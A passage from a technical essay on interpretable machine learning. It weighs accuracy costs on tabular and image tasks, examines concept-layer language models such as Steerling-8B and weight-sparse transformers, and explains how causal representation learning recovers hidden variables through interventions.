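The researchers tested the path by reversing labels in real datasets. As they added noise, the decision trees that performed best on held-out data became shallower. In 12 datasets, the number of nearly optimal trees rose on average as they reversed up to a quarter of the labels. They also computed Rashomon ratios for trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and the ratio fell as the models became more complex. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes more from experiments than from proofs.

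A high ratio in a simple class doesn't by itself show that the class is good enough. A class that contains only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone" has a ratio of at least one half, because the better of the two always counts as nearly optimal, but both are useless to a bank. The evidence that a simpler class can compete comes from the held-out test in the third step, which an analyst has to run for each new problem with a strong black box included.

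### What comparisons on tables show

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings, with 68,500 runs in total. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This refutes the idea that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but black boxes could still have a small advantage on average, or a large one on a few datasets.

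The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used in the comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The most accurate methods for predicting quantities were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models trained by boosting, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. For yes-or-no questions, no method was reliably ahead. A study that uses a plain linear model to represent all interpretable methods can therefore exaggerate the accuracy lost to interpretability. In the same comparison, methods that search for a very compact model took much longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax".

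Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains one entirely on artificial tables generated from random cause-and-effect equations. A user gives the trained network some rows with known answers and some without, and it predicts the missing answers without adjusting its weights. Such a network has some protection against overfitting even without being simple, because it has already learned from other tables what plausible relationships look like. The argument that a large class of models is likely to be misled by a small dataset is therefore weaker against these networks than against one trained from scratch.

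TabArena, a continually updated benchmark, shows how strong they are. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 and rated the methods with Elo scores, as in chess. A method with a lead of $d$ points should win on a given dataset with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports these scores among 37 methods:

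| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the best linear version |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM, a foundation model | 1,883 | 99% |
| RealMLP, a tuned neural network | 1,558 | 95% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | 1,033 | – |
| Linear model, default settings | 897 | 31% |

Newer models have overtaken TabFM. The model in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) beats it by 84 points, and the paper reports that the top ten consists of foundation models and systems that automatically tune and combine many models.

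These rankings contradict the claim that the choice of algorithm hardly matters on tabular data. They don't show how much the methods differ in accuracy, because Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A network that beat the linear model by a tenth of a percentage point on every dataset would earn the same score as one that beat it by ten percentage points. The scores also depend on which methods are compared. The foundation model TabICLv2 has 1,651 points among the 37 methods and 1,561 in the ranking of 99 methods that Cheng and colleagues report.

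Linear models are also a poor proxy for additive models, which can fit curves to the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but less accurate where the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs. Part of the leading methods' advantage comes from combining models. Erickson and colleagues found that individual methods generally do best when they combine many tuned versions of the same model. Combining rule lists makes them unreadable, but averaging the scores of several additive models produces another additive model, so designers can get some of this benefit without making the model harder to read.

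Rudin's claim therefore holds up best when outcomes are noisy, columns are meaningful and the interpretable model is flexible, as in many lending and criminal justice problems. Analysts can no longer safely assume that the best black box has no accuracy advantage on tabular data in general. The gap on a particular table may be 0.1 points or 5, and an analyst can measure it in an afternoon because strong foundation models now work without tuning.

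### Images

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy on images. An interpretable model that works on raw pixels is possible only for very simple tasks. Rudin and Carlson show a linear model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with one weight per pixel. The weights are negative on the left and right of the image, where a zero has ink and a one does not. This works because the digits are centered. A goldfinch can appear anywhere in a photograph, so the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and sky in another, and no fixed weight works for both.

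The noise argument offers little help either. Birdwatchers will mostly agree on the species in a clear photograph, so a better model can keep improving until it makes almost no mistakes, and randomness can't explain a weaker model's extra mistakes.

Rudin nevertheless argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, and reports that prototype networks have been approximately as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But a prototype network keeps nearly all of the black box and changes only the last steps. The comparison therefore shows that the final stage can be made readable with little loss of accuracy, but not how much accuracy would be lost by making the whole computation readable, which nobody has managed for photographs.

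Even a readable final stage can greatly reduce accuracy if it restricts the information the network can use. Espinosa Zarlenga's strict bird classifier, with only 22 concepts, lost a lot of accuracy this way, whereas the one that Almudévar and colleagues built from a richer list of concepts lost little when they removed its leakage. For images, the loss of accuracy thus depends largely on whether people can name the features that distinguish the classes and whether anyone has labeled them.

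### When the difference matters

A bank that decides 10,000 applications a year makes 100 more mistakes for each percentage point of accuracy it gives up. Whether that is too many depends on how serious the mistakes are and on what the bank and its applicants gain in return. Setting the margin $\theta$ in the definition of the Rashomon set requires the same judgement, because $\theta$ determines how much worse a model may be and still count as equally good.

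Rudin proposes two rules that would make this judgement explicit. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule has the advantage that nobody has to define "the same performance" in advance, and it would force organisations to try an interpretable model at least once.

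Some of the gains from a simple model don't depend on anyone understanding it. Shorter forms, for instance, contain fewer typing errors. Other gains go to the people who build the model, as when the New York team found real errors in its data. Interpretability plausibly improved the power-grid project's results in this way, but the project had no control group that worked with black boxes, so it's unclear how much of the improvement was due to interpretability.

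It is less clear that readable models help people make decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The models made essentially the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether participants could see how they worked. Participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at anticipating its predictions. However, they did not follow those predictions more closely, and participants who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them.

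These participants were members of the public doing a low-stakes task, and few people know what an unusual apartment should cost. A doctor who knows the patients might use a readable model better, and might well question one that assigns a low risk to people with asthma. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that people automatically catch more errors when they can see how a model works. A bank should test whether its loan officers catch a model's errors before it accepts a less accurate model so that they can correct it.

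## Language models trained to be interpretable

Language models are harder to make interpretable than models that classify birds or loans. A bird classifier has one task, and experts can list the features that matter for it. A language model may write about anything from tax law to Pokémon, choosing each word or part of a word from about 100,000 options called tokens, and nobody has a ready list of the concepts it needs. Experiments also take much more computation. CORELS found its rule list for Florida in under a minute, while the main training stage of Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' interpretable language model, took 320 processors about three weeks. Designers therefore can't easily train a second copy without the interpretability constraint to see how much the constraint hurts performance.

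### Concept bottlenecks for text

The problem is easier if the model only has to sort texts into a few classes. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to existing language models for this task. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. A second model measured how similar each text was to each concept. The researchers trained the concept layer to predict these similarities and a linear final layer to predict the class.

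They also corrected the labels automatically. If a concept came from the list for one class and the text belonged to another, they set that concept's label to zero. The table gives the percentage of texts that each version classified correctly. The black box is the same language model trained without a concept layer.

| Task | Concept layer | With corrected labels | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
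| Yelp reviews | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News topics | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

With the correction, the interpretable model matches the black box to within about half a percentage point. But the correction uses the right answer to set the concept labels. For example, if "praise for the music" is on the list for positive reviews, its label becomes zero for a negative film review that praises the music. The concept variable therefore reflects the reviewer's overall verdict as well as the presence of praise, which is leakage. The correction also removes some real labelling mistakes, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to leakage. The uncorrected model, which was 1 to 5 points behind the black box, gives a more cautious estimate of the performance lost by making the model interpretable.

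Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text. They report that it performs as well as a standard model and can detect toxic requests. But a model that writes on every subject has no short list of classes from which to derive its concepts.

### A list of 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues looked for an existing list that could cover the training data of a general language model. Some lists contained only single words, and others, such as the one for news topics, were too narrow. Features from sparse autoencoders did not have to match anything a person would recognise. They therefore built their own list by machine:

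1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model gave each passage free-form tags for its subject, purpose and tone.
2. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags by similarity, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to new passages, and used it to label all 11 billion passages in the training data.

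The final list has 33,732 labels. Most are topics, and about 80 describe tone. The labels on the training data are noisy. When a language model rated them on passages that the labelling model had not seen, the average score was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

To test whether people could recognise the concepts, the researchers also showed annotators only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. Annotators saw a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison on 34 of the concepts, annotators rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the word lists, but it doesn't show that a variable inside the trained model encodes only the concept it is named after.

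### How the concept layer produces a score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore blanked-out tokens and writes in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right. At each position, 32 ordinary layers turn the text into a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. A standard model would multiply $h$ by a vector $W_y$ to get the raw score for token $y$. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts:

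$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of labelled concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is a direction that the model has learned for it. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, whose content emerges during training. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave over. Since the output step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

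$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at any position. Suppose the model is choosing the next word in a text about a goldfinch, and that the score for "wing" has these parts:

| Part | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "birds" | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
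| "aircraft" | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| An unlabelled concept | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Remainder | | | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 8.0 |

If someone sets "birds" to zero and leaves everything else, including the remainder, unchanged, the score falls by exactly 3.6 points, to 4.4. If the layer recalculated the remainder after the edit, the remainder would make up the lost 3.6 points and the score would stay at 8.0.

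The contributions add up exactly because the remainder includes whatever the labelled directions fail to capture. The same would be true of thousands of arbitrary directions in an ordinary language model. The explanation is informative only if training has given the labelled directions their stated meanings and made them account for much of the total.

Madsen and colleagues use several training losses for this. One compares the concept strengths with the labels. Since a label covers a whole passage and not a particular word, they combine the strengths $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the blanked-out tokens $t$ into a single probability that the concept appears at least once:

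$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Three tokens with a strength of 0.5 each give $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$. A second loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones miss, and a third discourages linear overlap between the two groups. The researchers also randomly drop parts of the remainder during training to keep the model from relying on it too much.

How well the labelled concepts match their names depends heavily on details of this training. For much of it, the researchers often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels. When they phased out these replacements early in a smaller test model, the match, as rated by a language model, stalled near 2.6 out of 5 instead of rising to about 3.7. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the difference, because the model predicted text no worse.

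### What the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues report a concept contribution of 0.876 for Steerling-8B before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. They calculate it as

$$\frac{|\text{labelled}| + |\text{unlabelled}|}{|\text{labelled}| + |\text{unlabelled}| + |\text{remainder}|}$$

where each term is that part's total contribution to the score. In the example, this is 7 divided by 8, or 0.875. But the named concepts, "birds" and "aircraft", supply only 4.5 of the 8 points. The measure would also be 0.875 if they supplied half a point and the unlabelled concepts 6.5. It therefore doesn't establish coverage, the condition that labelled variables account for a stated share of the output. People could name the unlabelled concepts later, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder, but those names would be post-hoc explanations.

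The unlabelled concepts and the remainder are also side channels, so information about birds may remain there after "birds" is set to zero, as in the bird classifiers. The loss term that discourages overlap penalises only linear relationships, and the measured overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction tuning, on a scale with no upper limit. None of the study's four interpretability measures tests for leakage within the labelled concepts.

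The split also doesn't explain why "birds" had a strength of 0.9, since the 32 layers that computed this value remain opaque. To relate the output to the words of the prompt, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, with a blanked-out token, which appears in the model's training, as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the blank to the real word are states the model was trained on. The points between them are mixtures of a blank and a word, which never occur in training, although Madsen and colleagues say that the whole path consists of trained states.

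Another way to test the concepts is steering, in which a user adds a concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers to push the text towards that concept. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release in February, presented steering as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. The later results are more modest. A language model rated texts from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed a chosen concept and for their quality, averaged over 72 concepts:

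| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after the main training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training that included steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was considerably worse. After the main training stage, roughly a third of the concepts didn't respond at any steering strength, which the researchers attribute to not steering the model during training. The further training improved both scores, but the steered text was still less fluent than the earlier model's prompted text. The ratings cover random concepts from the list, so they aren't evidence that steering can replace safety training.

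### Is the cost a fixed offset?

The study's main claim is that interpretability adds a small overhead that stays fixed as the model grows. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the concept layer accounts for about 4 per cent of them, and this share would keep falling in larger models that use the same list of concepts. It is harder to tell whether the layer makes the model worse at predicting text.

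Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models in matched pairs, with and without the concept layer, for both ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models. The loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. At each of four levels of compute, meaning the total arithmetic spent on training, they estimated the lowest loss that any model size could reach. They then fitted a curve through the four points:

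$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the compute and a more negative $\alpha$ means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. A separate formula estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The brackets show 90 per cent intervals.

| Type of model | $\alpha$ | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
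| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The "fixed offset" is the difference in the exponents within each pair. With this difference fixed, the models' relative loss still changes with compute. Taken literally, the diffusion figures imply that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the interpretable model's loss by a further 4 per cent relative to the ordinary model's. The interpretable model would eventually have the lower loss, and its relative advantage would keep growing.

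There is little reason to believe this. The loss that remains with unlimited resources depends mainly on how unpredictable text is, so a concept layer should not lower it by a quarter or more. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the curves are likely steep because all the models use the same list of concepts, which is far too large for the smallest ones. In a model with 9 million parameters, the concept layer adds about 74 million more. The smallest interpretable models therefore perform unusually badly for their compute, which makes the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast. The paired runs show no sign of a growing penalty, but the oversized layers in the small models could be hiding one.

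The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude the study describes. Its four compute levels span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the interpretable ones. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and the study reports no ordinary counterpart of the same size.

The researchers checked whether the smaller runs could predict Steerling-8B's loss. Their better formula predicted 2.61 and the actual value was 2.72, so the model gave the correct token about 10 per cent less probability, on a typical position, than predicted. The simple curve did much worse, predicting 2.25. A miss of 0.11 is respectable over such a long extrapolation. However, the check doesn't show how an ordinary model would have done with the same compute, because the trend came from interpretable models.

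Steerling-8B's concept layer reduces performance only slightly, partly because it passes on all the information it receives. Its three parts, including the remainder, add up to the original hidden state. When the researchers created a real bottleneck by removing the remainder from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the model's loss rose substantially. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description, fell from 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing scores 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

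### Benchmark scores

Comparisons with other companies' models are less controlled. Guide Labs announced in February that Steerling-8B performed within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. The full study compares it with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent over seven benchmarks, about a tenth lower than the other models' average of 57.8 per cent. It beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but scored 16 points below OLMo 2 7B, the best of the group.

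The gap is much wider after instruction tuning, and performance after tuning matters more to most users. The tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 45.4 per cent for five peers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 49.2 per cent right, while LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, got 78.6 per cent.

These gaps can't be attributed to interpretability alone, because the models also differ in compute, data and design. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses had other causes. Its training data contained little mathematics or code, and the main training stage ended up blanking out about 80 per cent of the text, which left the model with too little context. As a result, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with less blanking and better data, raised the MMLU score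 by 17 points and the school mathematics score by 30. The comparison shows that an interpretable language model can be useful, but measuring how much the concept layer lowers performance at this size would require an otherwise identical model without it.

### Making the connections readable

Only the last step of Steerling-8B's computation is readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to simplify the whole computation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code. Nearly all the weights in these models are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others.

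Training starts with all the weights in use. After every update, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It gradually lowers the number it keeps until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The model then has difficulty spreading a concept over many units, because it has too few connections to recombine the parts.

To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

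One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. Near the start of the network, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model picks the matching mark.

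Across the tasks, removing just the circuits' few nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

A circuit for closing Python lists provided a stronger test, because researchers could use it to predict mistakes that nobody had looked for. A list inside another list needs two closing square brackets. The model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If two of the first 10 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.2, but with no more opening brackets it falls to 0.04 after 50 tokens. The researchers expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the full model did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

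Gao and colleagues took about a day to explain each of three circuits by hand, and they chose circuits that looked simple. Even in these circuits, the components have other roles. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. This makes it less likely that the three circuits were exceptions, though understanding each weight may not be enough to understand what thousands of them do together.

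Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, a far larger increase than a concept layer requires. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it more interpretable but less capable. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both more interpretable and more capable, so using more compute can ease the trade-off.

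They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness has to be tested by interventions like these. They propose training such models only on narrow, important kinds of text, such as those involving deception or refusal, where a partial explanation might be feasible.

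## How causal representation learning recovers hidden causes

People choose the concepts in a concept bottleneck model before training. Causal representation learning methods instead try to learn the variables from raw data. Researchers can prove that this is possible under certain assumptions, but they have had much less success getting the methods to work on real data.

### Causes as equations

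A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, use an example with three variables, in which the first affects the other two and the second affects the third. A sunny room can have the same structure. Let $s$ be the strength of the sunshine, $b$ how far the owner has closed the blind and $r$ the brightness of the room, each measured from its average:

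$$s := u_1, \qquad b := s + u_2, \qquad r := 4s - 2b + u_3$$

The noise terms $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The owner closes the blind further when the sun is stronger. Sunshine brightens the room, and closing the blind darkens it. The sign $:=$ means that the right side determines the left side, not the other way round.

Someone who only watches this room will think that the blind has no effect. When the blind is one unit further closed than usual, the sun is on average half a unit stronger, so the expected brightness is $4 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 1 = 0$, the same as on any other day. An intervention changes one variable or mechanism from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they were, so it replaces one equation and keeps the rest. If a visitor sets $b := 1$ whatever the weather, the average sunshine stays at 0 and the average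 brightness falls to −2.

The visitor's intervention is perfect, meaning the blind's position no longer depends on its usual causes. It would also be perfect if the visitor chose the position at random. A soft intervention changes the equation but may leave the causes in it, as when the owner starts to react half as strongly to the sun.

The equations can also show what would have happened on a particular afternoon if the blind had been in a different position. Suppose that $s = 1$, $b = 1.5$ and $r = 1.2$. The noise terms must then have been 1, 0.5 and 0.2. With the same noise but the blind at 0, the brightness would have been $4 - 0 + 0.2 = 4.2$.

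### When nobody has measured the variables

Most work on causality starts with variables that someone has already defined and measured. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, point out that real observations often don't come in this form. A camera in the room records thousands of pixels, and none of them is the sunshine or the blind. The usual way to write the problem is

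$$x = g(z), \qquad z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

where $z$ stands for the hidden causal variables, $x$ for the image and $g$ for an unknown mixing function that turns a state of the room into pixels. The task is to undo $g$ and to find the equations that connect the hidden variables. Full recovery is possible only if $g$ never turns two different states into the same image. If the camera recorded nothing but the average brightness, a dull day with an open blind could look exactly like a bright day with a closed one.

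Even a perfect method could not recover $z$ exactly, because the images don't determine the order of the variables or their units. Researchers therefore ask whether the variables are identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine them except for a stated set of harmless changes, such as reordering and rescaling. Identifiability doesn't guarantee that people will recognise the recovered variables, or that predictions based on them will stay accurate when conditions change.

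Many guarantees allow each recovered variable to differ from the true one by a nonlinear rescaling, which can be a problem. Researchers can't estimate an average effect on such a variable without further information, as Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*. Suppose a room's brightness is always 2 with an old blind, and 1 or 3 equally often with a new one. The new blind has no effect on the average brightness. But if a method recovers the square of the brightness, the average rises from 4 to 5, and the new blind seems to brighten the room.

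### Why more images don't help

The difficulty already appears with two hidden variables that have no effect on each other. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let $g$ simply rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

$$x_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a variance of $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$, so they are also independent standard normal variables. The cloud of data points looks the same from every angle, so collecting more points doesn't help identify the true axes.

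Normal distributions are a special case, because rotation usually changes a distribution detectably. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were uniform between 0 and 1, the points would fill a square, and a rotation would tilt it. Independent component analysis uses such differences to undo a linear mixture of independent variables that are not normal.

A camera is not a linear function, however, and the problem returns when $g$ can be nonlinear. We can transform each uniform variable to follow a normal distribution, rotate the result by 45 degrees, and then apply the inverse transformation to each coordinate. The new variables are again independent and uniform over the same square. The point $(0.9, 0.5)$ maps to about $(0.82, 0.82)$. If $z_1$ then drops to 0.5 while $z_2$ stays the same, the new coordinates become $(0.5, 0.5)$, so changing one true variable has changed both new ones.

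Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that samples alone are generally not enough to undo a nonlinear mixture of independent variables. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a stronger result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Any set of two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density has infinitely many alternative sets that produce exactly the same data, and in these sets every new variable depends on every old one. A method that uses only the data can't tell which set produced it, so it must give the wrong answer for at least one of them.

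Real images might still have some structure that helps methods find the true variables. Locatello and colleagues looked for this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image datasets. The random starting values and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true variables.

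The causal relations among the hidden variables are also ambiguous. Even if somebody had measured the sunshine and the blind, their correlation would not show whether the sun affects the blind, the blind affects the sun, or a third variable affects both.

### What an intervention adds

Now suppose that something raises the variance of $z_1$ from 1 to 4 and leaves $z_2$ alone.

| | First variance | Second variance | Covariance |
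|---|---|---|---|
| Either pair of axes, before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True axes, after | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated axes, after | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The round cloud is now an ellipse, longest along $z_1$. This changes only one number on the true axes but all three on the rotated axes. For axes at any angle $\theta$ to the true ones, the three changes are $3\cos^2\theta$, $3\sin^2\theta$ and $3\sin\theta\cos\theta$. Only one of these is nonzero when $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and all three are nonzero at any other angle. A method that chooses the description with the fewest changes will therefore select the true axes, up to their order and direction.

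This preference rests on what Schölkopf and colleagues call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few causal mechanisms at once. In the room, a visitor who opens the blind may change nearly every pixel but replaces only one equation.

The preference can also lead to the wrong answer. Suppose an event had given both true variables a variance of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5. On the rotated axes, this event would have changed only one variance, so the method would have chosen those axes, and the data would have looked just as convincing as before.

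Other changes provide too little information to separate the variables. If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would have stayed round. With a third variable, the change in $z_1$ would have revealed the $z_1$ axis, but the other two variables could still have been rotated into each other. Joshi and colleagues give an example from language, where a method can't recover the sentiment and topic of texts as separate variables if they always change together. Strong guarantees therefore tend to require a separate change to every variable.

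### Four sources of extra information

The most informative data are pairs of images, one from before an intervention and one from after it, with the same noise in both. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, proved that such pairs identify all the hidden variables and the causal graph, which shows which variable directly affects which. The result holds up to reordering and a separate rescaling of each variable. Nobody has to record which variable changed, but the proof needs several conditions:

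- Each intervention is perfect, draws the new value at random and affects at most one variable.
- Every variable is the target in some of the pairs.
- The variables are continuous, and anyone who knew them all could work out the noise, as in the room.
- Different states always give different images, and the mixing function is smooth.

The proof takes two models that fit the pairs equally well and considers the function that translates one model's variables into the other's. With three variables, a pair of states consists of six numbers. An intervention on the blind leaves only four of them free: three for the first state and one for the blind's new position. Interventions on different variables restrict the six numbers in different ways, so the translation must match each intervention target in one model with a single target in the other. The blind's new position is also independent of the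 first state, so the matching variable's new value must be too. This is only possible if the matching variable depends on the blind alone. The translation can therefore only reorder and rescale the variables.

Pairs of this kind are rare outside simulations, because the noise seldom stays the same. Other methods use several datasets, called environments, gathered under different conditions, and the images don't need to be paired across them. Their guarantees are often weaker. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), in its overview of this work, describes a result in which soft interventions on every variable, one at a time, are enough to recover the graph up to a relabelling of the variables. In other results, each learned variable may still be a mixture of a true variable and its neighbours in the graph. For example, a learned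 variable for the blind could also partly measure the sunshine.

A third kind of method requires a record of the intervention targets. CITRIS, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from sequences of images. According to *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which uses CITRIS as one component, the method must be told which variable, if any, an intervention changed at each time step. CITRIS also assumes that causes take at least one step to have an effect. A hidden variable may consist of several numbers, such as a position in space, and CITRIS is guaranteed to recover only the parts that the interventions can single out.

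Changes over time in how a process develops can help recover hidden causes, even without a record of interventions. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) uses these changes to recover variables that affect each other both immediately and after a delay. On artificial data, the learned variables had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the true ones, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 for an older method. The tests on real data measured only how well the learned variables helped with forecasting.

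The proofs establish what a method would recover with unlimited data and perfect training. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) addresses the more realistic case of few environments and limited samples.

### One algorithm, step by step

Brehmer and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm. They first tried to learn the variables and an explicit graph at the same time, but training could get stuck on a wrong graph because each is hard to learn without the other. Their second design, the implicit latent causal model, avoids this problem by working with the noise and leaving the graph until after training.

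The afternoon in the sunny room shows why this helps. If a visitor opens the blind, the state changes from $(1, 1.5, 1.2)$ to $(1, 0, 4.2)$, so both the blind and the brightness change. Under the original equations, the noise that would have produced the first state is $(1, 0.5, 0.2)$. For the second state it is $(1, -1, 0.2)$, since a blind at 0 with sunshine of 1 requires $u_2 = -1$. The two differ only in the entry for the blind, which is the variable the visitor changed. The researchers proved that this holds for all models that meet their conditions.

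For each pair of images, training goes through these steps:

1. An encoder network estimates the noise behind each image, giving a list $e$ for the first and $\tilde{e}$ for the second.
2. The algorithm compares the lists and estimates how likely each variable is to be the target. A variable whose entry has changed more gets a higher probability.
3. For each possible target, the algorithm makes all the other entries equal in the two lists.
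4. Another network, the solution function $s_i$, turns the target's new noise value into the new value of the causal variable, $\tilde{z}_i = s_i(\tilde{e}_i;\, e_{\text{others}})$.
5. A decoder network reconstructs both images from the two lists.
6. The algorithm adjusts all the networks to make the reconstructions more accurate and to bring the estimated values closer to the assumed distributions. The noise behind the first image should be standard normal, with independent entries. The target's new value should also be standard normal, whatever the other noise values are.

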